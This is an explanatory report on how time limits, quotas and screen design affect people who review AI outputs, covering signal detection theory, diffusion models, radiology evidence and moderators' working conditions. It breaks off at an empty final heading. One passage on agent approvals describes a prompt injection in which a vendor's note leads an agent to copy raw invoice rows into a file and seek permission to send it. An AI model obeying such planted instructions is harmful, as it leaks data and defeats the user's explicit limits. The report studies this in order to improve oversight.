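# How interface design and time pressure affect people who review AI outputs

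## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how their errors are counted

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what an AI system has produced, or what it proposes to do, before anyone relies on it. The person is the reviewer, and each thing they judge is an item, such as a label, an answer, a post, a scan, or a proposed command. A fault is anything in the item that the reviewer ought to catch. Companies and public bodies use review because AI systems make mistakes, and they often assume that the reviewer will stop those mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) doubts this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which separates oversight that improves decisions from "a merely procedural formality" and lists many cases in which a person was present and made little difference.

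Reviewers' errors depend partly on who they are, but much depends on how the work is set up, including how many seconds each item gets, which answer is already on the screen and which button approves it.

### One review, from arrival to decision

Coop, an open-source console for content moderators, is a typical example. According to ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*, a moderator picks a queue and presses "Start Reviewing", and the console opens the oldest job. The same page shows the reported post, the reason for the report, the account behind the post, other content from the same user, and the written policy. The moderator can ignore the report, move the job to another queue, or take one of the actions that the platform has configured. After each decision, the next job loads automatically, until the queue is empty or the moderator stops. The console never gives the same job to two moderators,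 so by default one moderator decides each job.

Other review work follows much the same cycle. An item arrives with some evidence and perhaps a machine's suggestion. The reviewer reads, decides, and clicks or presses a key, and the next item appears. Handling time is the time from opening an item to deciding on it.

People review AI outputs in four kinds of work, the simplest of which is rating or labelling. For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in business software, two people checked a model's labels on 120 conversation turns by marking each turn as grounded or ungrounded, without seeing the model's label or each other's answers. They disagreed on six turns, all among the 60 that the model had labelled ungrounded.

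Moderation is the second, and there a reviewer may have only seconds to judge a post that an automated system has flagged.

Signing off on drafts and diagnoses takes longer. Software that listens to a medical consultation can now write the clinical note, which the clinician edits and approves. *For the record*, a review of these tools, reports a mean of 4.5 minutes of editing per note in simulation. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which doctors did much worse. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an inaccuracy or a dangerous omission, and sent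 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edit. According to Medical Economics, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

The newest kind of review is approving the actions of agents, AI systems that use tools to run commands, move files or send messages. The agent pauses before a risky step so that a person can allow or deny it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little the request may reveal. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the fault occurred several steps earlier.

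### Four possible outcomes

Suppose for now that every item is either sound or faulty, and that the reviewer either approves it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below come from a study by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 people made 960 decisions on actions proposed by agents. Half of those actions breached the user's instructions. The counts cover only the 20 people who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action.

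| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty item** | Missed fault: 66 | Caught fault: 54 |
| **Sound item** | Correct approval: 110 | False alarm: 10 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 54 of 120, or 45%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects or wrongly changes, here 10 of 120, or 8%. The approval rate is the share of all items, faulty or sound, that the reviewer approves, here 176 of 240, or 73%.

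The same table fits the other kinds of work with small adjustments. In a moderation queue, choosing "ignore" counts as approval, and taking down a harmless post counts as a false alarm. A long draft may contain several errors, so it makes more sense to count statements than documents. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, scores individual statements, counting each corrected error as a hit and each changed true statement as a false alarm.

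A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who denies every request catches every fault. An interface that only frightens reviewers into denying more requests will also look effective if nobody counts the sound requests they denied. Hossain and colleagues therefore report both rates.

### Seeing less and rejecting less

Suppose a company changes its review screen and reviewers go from catching 80% of faulty outputs to catching 60%. They may now find it harder to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, or they may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before they reject one. The difference matters because better evidence on the screen might fix the first problem, while a change in instructions or incentives might fix the second.

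Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, can separate the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. The idea is that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary, so sound and faulty items form two overlapping bell curves along one scale. The reviewer draws a line somewhere on that scale and rejects whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision threshold, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the two rates:

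d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell sound from faulty at all. A positive c means a leaning towards approval, a negative one a leaning towards rejection. The company's drop from 80% to 60% could then come about in either of these ways:

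| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| New screen, people reject less | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| New screen, people see less | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

When people watching a display for rare signals start to catch fewer of them, the change in false alarms can show why. According to Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, false alarms rise if sensitivity has declined and fall if the threshold for reporting a signal has moved up. They also warn that false alarms have no room to fall if they are close to zero from the start, as they are in a lot of review work, which makes the two explanations impossible to tell apart.

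In practice, d′ and c often change together. Besides the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues tested a screen that quoted the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. The 20 people who used it caught 91 of 120 faulty requests and wrongly denied 17 of 120 sound ones. These counts give a d′ of 1.77, compared with 1.26 for the conventional prompt, and a c of 0.19, compared with 0.75. So people were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and they were also more willing to deny requests. Figures pooled over 20 people are rough, but a reader who saw only the catch rate would have attributed the whole gain to better discernment.

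A reviewer's threshold can also shift without a change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone, so they made a different mix of errors. (A "hit" here is a theme correctly accepted, whereas in the table above it is a fault correctly rejected.) Prior knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible as novices, but a study of lay people solving word puzzles is weak evidence for that.

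The most one-sided errors came from reviewers that were themselves AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations based on customer reviews. They varied how detailed an account of the supposed checking came with each recommendation, and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. The models caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But in the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed, a change that the catch rate alone would not have shown. Labelling the reviews cut these false alarms sharply but did not eliminate them.

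A reviewer who catches every fault in a small batch has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add one half to the number of catches and one to the number of faulty items, and to do the same with the number of false alarms and the number of fault-free items. "Sensitivity" here means d′, but in medicine and machine learning it usually means the catch rate itself, so a radiology paper and a psychology paper may use the word for different quantities.

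The theory also gives a best place for the threshold, which depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states it as a likelihood ratio, that is, how many times likelier the evidence must be for a faulty item than for a sound one before rejection pays:

β* = [P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

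If 3% of items are faulty and the stakes are equal for faulty and sound items, the ratio is 97 to 3, or about 32, and a sensible reviewer approves nearly everything. If the stakes are 32 times as high for faulty items, the ratio drops to about 1 and the reviewer should reject far more readily.

### Agreement and rubber-stamping

A high approval rate therefore does not show that the reviewer has stopped looking. If 30 of 1,000 items are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 items at random without reading any also approves 97%, but on average catches 0.9 faulty items and rejects 29 sound ones. That reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate are both 3%, and their d′ is zero. Accuracy is not much help either, because the random reviewer is right on about 94% of the items and someone who approves all 1,000 unread is right on 97%.

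Real approval rates are common but hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge cases independently. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Interpreting either figure requires knowing the fault rate (the share of items that are faulty) and which items people rejected.

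Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have changed the decision. Justified agreement can look identical from outside, since the reviewer also approves the item, but after examining it and finding it sound. The two differ in what the reviewer would have done with a faulty item. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This check catches a reviewer who approves everything, but it would pass the random reviewer above, whose 3% rejection rate matches the 3% fault rate.

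Reviewers' activity is also weak evidence that they are catching errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze, clicks and pulse of 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily found defects that made the code fail visibly, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Many of those who missed a silent defect had run checks, but these were too generic to reveal it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms record how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject outputs, on the grounds that an agent whose approvals are pro forma is in effect more autonomous than the firm's policy claims. Such records can suggest that reviewers are approving outputs without proper checks. To confirm or rule this out, reviewers must be tested on items with known faults, which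 is why some organisations plant them in the queue.

### What other fields can and cannot tell about AI review

Approving AI agents' actions is a new job, and there is little research on it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as either largely conceptual or made up of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Annotators, content moderators, medical image readers and baggage screeners also judge one item after another, and their work has been measured for much longer. These older fields offer evidence from real work, though the items differ from agents' actions. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) sorted 2,937,312 readings of screening mammograms in Norway into the four cells of the table. Baggage screeners look for very rare threats, and their scanners can project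 fictional ones into the X-ray image so that employers know which of these each person missed. Annotation projects often have several people label the same item, which shows where they disagree, and content moderation provides experience of people judging flagged material quickly.

Reviewers' motives differ, which is one reason for caution. A programmer who denies an agent's request delays their own project, whereas a baggage screener has no stake in a particular suitcase getting through. The EDPS recounts that in the Australian Robodebt scheme, staff formally responsible for checking automated debt notices worked under targets that rewarded volume and passed many notices without proper review. The participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unpaid volunteers who had no deadline and no project of their own at risk.

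Reviewers' expertise varies as much. A radiologist has trained for years on one type of image, whereas the person approving a shell command may be unable to read it. Review times also vary, from a few seconds for a flagged image to a median of 33 seconds for the fuller agent prompt and several minutes for a clinical note. An agent's record of its steps can take even longer to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed small but consequential errors in such records. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Findings from quick visual tasks, such as spotting a knife, may not apply to tasks that require reading.

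Review tasks also differ in whether a true answer exists. A suitcase either contains a weapon or doesn't, but whether a comment is toxic depends partly on the community that reads it. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can score the detection of unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore treats its two reviewers' agreed labels as a corroborating reference, not as the truth. Without an accepted answer, the four cells can't be filled in, and researchers can measure only how often reviewers differ.

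Fault rates are higher in laboratory studies than in nearly all real review queues, whether or not the queues involve AI. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were faulty, as were four of the 18 replies that the doctors saw. A person who has just found a fault in every second request has good reason to suspect the next one, unlike a programmer reviewing the hundredth routine prompt of the day.

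## How time per item affects accuracy

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. When reviewers spend less time on each item, how many more faults they miss depends on why they are faster. Some reviewers are quick because they know the work well or because the items are easy, and their speed is no cause for concern. Reviewers who are quick because someone told them to hurry are more likely to miss faults.

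### Gathering evidence until there is enough

The best-known account of the trade-off between speed and accuracy is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a random walk. In this model, a reviewer deciding whether to approve or reject an item receives evidence bit by bit, some of it misleading, and keeps a running total. The total starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the reviewer answers as soon as it reaches one.

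The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence moves the total towards the correct boundary, so a clear-cut item has a high drift. The noise, s, is the size of the random fluctuations, which sometimes carry the total to the wrong boundary. The distance between the boundaries, a, stands for how much evidence the reviewer wants before answering. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two formulas that, with the letters changed to match, read:

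error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(av/2s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Decision time excludes the time spent taking in the item and pressing the key, and its units are arbitrary. The value of s is 1 throughout the table.

| | v | a | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Reviewer hurries | 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.23 |
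| Reviewer takes extra care | 1 | 3 | 5% | 1.36 |
| Harder item | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Easier item, or a more skilled reviewer | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.48 |

Moving the boundaries from 2 apart to 1 apart reduces decision time by 70% and more than doubles the errors. Moving them from 2 apart to 3 adds slightly more time than the first change saved, but lowers the error rate by only seven percentage points. Each increase in time therefore improves accuracy less than the one before, and cutting time adds the most errors where people already decide quickly.

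Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, tested how difficulty and speed instructions affected students who watched moving dots and pressed a key for left or right. In one experiment, they varied the share of dots that moved together. As it fell from 50% to 5%, accuracy dropped from 94% to 58% and the mean response time rose from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. In another, they told 14 students to be as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurate as possible in others. The speed instruction cut median response times by 120 to 200 milliseconds and accuracy by no more than six percentage points. The model could explain the whole difference by changing only the distance between its boundaries, which represents how much evidence a person needs before responding.

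Both formulas assume that people stop when they have enough evidence. They can't do this when a screen gives every item the same number of seconds. For a decision forced at time T, Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate as Φ(−(v/s)√T), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With v and s at 1 and T at 0.76, the error rate is 19%, compared with 12% for a reviewer who spends the same time on average but chooses when to stop. That reviewer answers early when evidence accumulates quickly and uses the time saved on items where it does not. If the model is a fair guide, setting a target for average handling time should reduce accuracy less than giving every item the same time.

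Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, which excludes tasks such as reasoning. Even content moderators, who may have only seconds for a post, usually need longer than that. Someone checking a clinical note judges dozens of statements, goes back to earlier ones and looks things up. The model is only an analogy for such work, and its formulas can't predict how many errors a 30-second limit would cause.

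Hurrying may affect the drift as well as the boundaries. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* (2023), a paper on models of this kind, reports that several researchers have found that instructions to be fast change the drift. This seems likely in document review, where a hurried person may skip whole paragraphs and so decide on evidence that is both worse and less complete.

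### Five radiologists at double speed

Reading medical images is closer to reviewing long AI outputs, since a single CT examination consists of hundreds of images and takes minutes to read. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey. The researchers selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, sorted them into four levels of difficulty, and established an average reporting time for each of five radiologists. Each radiologist then reported a random set of 12 scans at normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed.

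The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed, and the fifth did better.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the test treats the readings as independent, although they came from only five people. Even on that assumption, the true increase could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The result looks weaker still if one counts radiologists instead of readings. If speed made no difference and each radiologist was as likely to get better as to get worse, at least four of the five would get worse about 19% of the time. The study gives reasonable grounds for thinking that some radiologists miss more when they have to double their speed, but it doesn't show how much more a typical radiologist would miss. It also doesn't cover a speed-up of 10%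 or 20%, which a manager is more likely to ask for. The comparison uses only misses, so it doesn't show whether the hurried radiologists saw less or only reported less, though data on their false alarms might have settled that.

How much a time limit reduces accuracy also depends on how obvious the fault is. In laboratory tests with chest X-rays, readers missed more cancers when they had a second or less than when they had at least four seconds. In some of these tests, readers did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. They nearly always noticed obvious cancers, even in a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

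### Slow readings with more errors

In everyday practice, the fastest radiologists are often at least as accurate as their colleagues. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, two radiologists who reviewed the research, found no credible link between speed and accuracy. Those who think speed is harmless argue that knowing a type of scan well makes radiologists both faster and more accurate. Others argue that pressure to produce more leads to inattention and missed findings.

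Muroff and Berlin fairly object that many of the studies used only a few radiologists and a limited number of scans, and that it is hard to separate the effect of speed from those of fatigue, distraction and long hours. But they then conclude that speed does not influence accuracy. This does not follow, because weaknesses that prevent the studies from establishing an effect would also prevent them from ruling one out.

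Expertise probably explains a good part of the pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of people searching brain scans for weak spots in arteries, the more experienced readers were faster and more accurate. Readers who more often felt unsure took longer and were right less often.

Comparing different radiologists mixes speed with skill, so it is more informative to compare the same person's good and bad readings. Researchers at a large academic medical centre matched 564 brain and spine imaging examinations that contained a diagnostic error with 1,019 that did not, by radiologist and type of examination. The readings with errors took longer, averaging 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but longer times were associated with errors after the researchers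 adjusted for how busy the shift was, whether it fell on a weekend and other circumstances. They measured reading time crudely, as the minutes since the radiologist had finished the previous report, so a phone call in between would count as reading.

The same errors also tended to come from busier shifts, which averaged 50 examinations, compared with 45 for the error-free readings. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, use similar evidence to argue for limits on volume. They found 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts with up to 26 examinations, and 2.58 on busier ones. They chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, which tends to exaggerate a difference. The rate also fell to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more examinations, although there were few of those. And the number of scans in a shift is a poor measure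 of the time spent on each, because a radiologist who reads 60 may have rushed or stayed late.

Examinations per hour are a closer measure of handling time. In nearly three million cases from a company that reads scans remotely, shifts with an error averaged 13 examinations an hour and shifts without one averaged 11. However, the rates in the two groups overlapped widely, and a shift with more examinations also has more chances to contain an error.

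Speed may matter more for some errors than for others. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) examined 254 errors from one academic hospital. In 190, the radiologist overlooked an abnormality, and in the other 64, the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Where records of the shift were available, radiologists who overlooked something had been reading an average of 6.0 cases an hour, compared with 5.0 for those who misjudged what they saw. Oversights also tended to come later in the shift, at about the 24th case, compared with about the 18th for misjudgements.

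Patel and colleagues found that the errors made on fast shifts were more often failures to notice. They had no error-free readings for comparison, so they could not show that fast reading produces more errors overall. If the same pattern of errors holds for AI outputs, hurried reviewers would mainly overlook faults they would have recognised if they had looked in the right place.

### Being fast and being hurried

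These findings need not conflict with the double-speed experiment, because a short handling time can have different causes. In the experiment, the researchers made radiologists read faster than their own pace. In ordinary practice, radiologists largely decide how long to look, and they look longer when there is more to see. In *Association between time spent interpreting, level of confidence, and accuracy* (Carney, Bogart and colleagues, 2012), 119 radiologists read sets of 109 screening mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging reported that they spent more time on images from women who had been called back for further tests than on the rest.

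The drift-diffusion model reproduces both patterns. In the table of its results, hurrying and a harder item each raise the error rate to 27%, but hurrying shortens the decision while difficulty lengthens it. If half of a reviewer's items are easy (v = 2) and half are hard (v = 0.5), and the reviewer keeps the boundaries 2 apart for all of them, the overall error rate is 14%. Wrong decisions take 0.90 on average and correct ones 0.67, because nearly all the mistakes happen on the hard items, which are also slower. Hurrying by moving the boundaries to 1 apart would raise the error rate to 25%, even though an analyst who saw only these times might conclude that reviewers should speed up.

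Ratcliff and McKoon show that the pattern can also reverse, with errors tending to be faster than correct answers when the boundaries are close together. The running total does not always start midway between the boundaries, and when it starts nearer the wrong one, the short distance often leads to a quick mistake. Error rates may therefore rise with handling time in a relaxed queue and fall with it in a rushed one. To find out how a time limit affects accuracy, an organisation has to assign different limits at random to comparable items and count both misses and false alarms, because the effect cannot be determined from ordinary logs, however many decisions they contain.

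Lawyers have nonetheless used such logs to argue that a doctor was careless. In an American malpractice case from 2020, a radiologist had missed bleeding around a patient's brain. Keystroke records showed the radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT examination of the head and neck. The patient's lawyer argued that this came to half a second per image and was too little time.

Time per image is a poor measure of how carefully someone looked. A typical radiologist's workload in American private practice is equivalent to about 34 CT examinations a day, and researchers in 2010 counted an average of 679 images per examination. After interruptions and breaks, that leaves less than a second for each image. But many of the images show the same anatomy in a different plane or thickness, and radiologists scroll through a stack of images much as they would watch a film.

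Nobody has yet established a minimum reading time that would protect patients, so a rule such as "at least 30 seconds per item" would be a guess, and reviewers could satisfy it just by waiting. Forcing reviewers to slow down also has drawbacks. Scans wait longer to be read, and people who keep looking may start to doubt correct findings. In one study of trainee radiologists, observations made towards the end of a search were more often false alarms than real abnormalities. These drawbacks do not make a very fast pace safe.

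AI assistance makes handling times even harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), the median reading time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds with AI assistance, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. One reader with 17 years' experience went from 9 seconds to 3, while two others hardly changed. In the model's terms, the AI may have raised the drift by supplying useful evidence, or the readers may have settled for less evidence of their own. Average accuracy can't be used to distinguish these explanations if the AI is usually right, so doing so requires examining the cases in which it was wrong. Adding a time limit may make people rely more on the AI's advice, depending partly on when the advice appears.

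### How much there is to read

A time limit that is generous for a short written output can be too short to read a long one. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 42-word answer takes about 10 seconds to read once and a 150-word answer takes about 38.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 professionals reviewed ChatGPT's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer consisted of step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion, and the participants judged whether it was correct. Eight answers were sound. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. They then divided the answers into short, medium and long by word count.

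The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals for the catch rate. Each false-alarm rate is one minus their figure for sound answers, and d′ is calculated from the catch and false-alarm rates.

| Length of answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% | 0.32 |

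People did best on answers of medium length. On short ones, they rejected sound answers slightly more often than faulty ones, so they did no better than guessing. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium-length answer gives people enough reasoning to work with and does not overwhelm them.

The evidence for such a sweet spot is weak. There were only seven faulty answers across the three lengths, and each question had an answer of only one length, so the result could also arise if the medium-length errors happened to be easier to spot. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but it could not do this reliably with so few questions. The confidence intervals for short and medium answers also overlap.

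Friedman and colleagues did not measure reading time either. People may have done worse on long answers because they had more to weigh up, were tired or skimmed. Repeating the experiment and recording how long each answer stayed on the screen could begin to separate these explanations.

The kind of error also matters. The planted conclusions contradicted sound reasoning, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two, without solving the problem. Some noticed, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end", but participants tended to go along with the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues therefore propose separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the screen to make a mismatch easier to see, but they have not tested that layout.

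## Quotas and accuracy targets at work

Most people who review AI outputs for a living cannot choose how long to spend on each item. Their employer sets a quota, either a required number of items per shift or a limit on the time per item, and often an accuracy target too. Reviewers can often meet both without properly examining the difficult items, where human judgement matters most, so an accuracy target may not stop them from rushing.

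### How employers score reviewers

*Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes how platforms measure moderators' work, though it warns that companies use the same names for different things. Platforms track the mean or median handling time and the share of cases that exceed a target time. A video takes longer to review than a comment, so they usually compare averages only among similar reviews.

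A second person re-checks some of a reviewer's past decisions, and the quality rate is the share they judge correct. Many platforms also track how often users appeal successfully. Appeals mainly expose wrongful removals, because people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain, and only some platforms let people who report a post appeal when it stays up. A reviewer who approves posts too readily will therefore have few decisions overturned on appeal.

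Speed is much easier to measure than quality. TSPA notes that handling times come from event logs and need no extra reviewing, whereas every quality check takes someone else's time. An employer can therefore time every decision but usually has to judge accuracy from a sample, and small samples are unreliable. Suppose an auditor checks 20 decisions and requires at least 19 to be right. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would pass about 39% of these audits, and one who is right 97% of the time would fail about 12%.

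### Nineteen seconds per post

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of moderating under these targets, based on interviews with 16 content moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift. That leaves about 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour of breaks. In that time they had to apply long and often confidential guidelines to posts from several continents. They also had to be at least 95% accurate, which allows about 75 errors per shift.

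The quota affected which action moderators chose as well as how carefully they looked. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) describes an Indian platform where removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while de-ranking it (making it less visible) took four. A 28-year-old audio moderator said she would never recommend de-ranking because of the time it took. She skipped items flagged for it, such as impersonations, and these often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The University of Queensland reports the opposite mistake on some platforms, where moderators were more likely to remove problematic content altogether because de-ranking took longer.

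Another moderator's supervisor told her to make sure no words the software had highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. The researchers watched her delete the highlighted words without considering the context. This resembles automation bias, but she was also doing what her supervisor had asked. Other moderators reduced the guidelines to a short list of clear violations that they could remember and apply quickly. Moderators could lose their jobs for missing a target. A message to one freelance moderator's work group told people who couldn't complete their targets that they could leave.

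Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that moderators looked for an answer that would seem reasonable, which may differ from the answer a colleague would give on the same post. Interviews and a few observed screen-share sessions can show that moderators take such shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many errors a lower quota would prevent.

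The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews in India, reports that content moderators have targets for both quality and quantity and often decide within a few seconds. An interviewee in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* received a daily quality report. An older article, Worldcrunch's *Facebook moderators, 'the clandestine guardians of what a contemporary network puts out'*, described people deleting up to 1,500 items per shift, and a former moderator said that Facebook tracked toilet breaks. The 1,500 figure may refer to items reviewed, since deleting that many would mean reviewing many more.

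A single quota also treats easy and hard queues alike. For the thesis *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, Kataria (2026), who works at the Indian outsourcing company Wipro, studied moderators through interviews, focus groups and observation. The study found that complex or unfamiliar content lowered moderators' daily performance because they had to look things up. Their performance was steadier on disturbing but simple content once they had become used to it. Two equally capable moderators may therefore get different scores because of the queue they work on, and both have a reason to avoid unfamiliar cases.

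Some moderators have more time for each decision. Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023), in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, interviewed 19 in-house staff at a mid-sized platform they call FanBase. Established moderators there handled 500 reports a week, which in a 40-hour week is almost five minutes each, 15 times as long as in India. They could ask colleagues for a second opinion and had to get one before deleting a very large chat room. One group spent an hour or two debating what to do about election misinformation. FanBase's moderators still found the work exhausting, and the interviews don't show whether the extra time made their decisions more accurate.

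*Delete or not to Delete* (2022), a conference abstract from Delft University of Technology, poses the question of how measuring time affects moderators' work but gives no answer. The project involved coding 1,600 pieces of content under international law, national law and Meta's rules to imitate moderation.

### Five minutes for an essay

People who rate chatbot answers work under similar limits. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is data work for AI counted* describes average handling time as one of the most widely used metrics in the industry. When Google's search raters began comparing chatbot answers, they had 60 seconds to several minutes per task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. Some said they were guessing because they had no time to research technical topics. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who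 say they're overworked, underpaid* quotes a Bloomberg report that deadlines for checking answers, including answers about medication doses, could be as short as three minutes.

For the 2025 report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. 69% of those surveyed had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time, and 33% did so frequently every week. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. It is good evidence that such time limits exist, but weaker evidence of how many raters face them.

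The interviews show how a time estimate can cut a worker's pay. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the worker took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. At $14 an hour, a wage that other Telus workers reported, that would halve effective pay to $7. A former worker at Outlier, another supplier, had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,200 words once would take all five minutes. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour, and anyone who had not finished got no pay.

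Skipping a task can be the right decision when a rater lacks the knowledge to judge it. Google used to encourage its raters to pass such tasks to someone better informed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. This gives raters who lack both time and expertise more reason to guess.

Only 14% of the raters surveyed said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. Some companies automatically suspend workers who miss a target. Among respondents, 31% had been suspended, though not necessarily for missing a target, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker recalled a manager telling raters they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster.

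*digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) is a more recent first-person account. After a career in local government, where staff delayed launches for weeks to fix a bug, Salomons took online work that included reviewing AI outputs. The software timed each task and reassigned it if the worker took too long. Salomons was comfortable with computers but still had to rush, and came to see the fixed time limits as "a crazy reverse incentive" for work that needed accuracy. This is one person's experience on a few projects, but it closely matches what the surveyed workers described.

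### Meeting the target without judging the item

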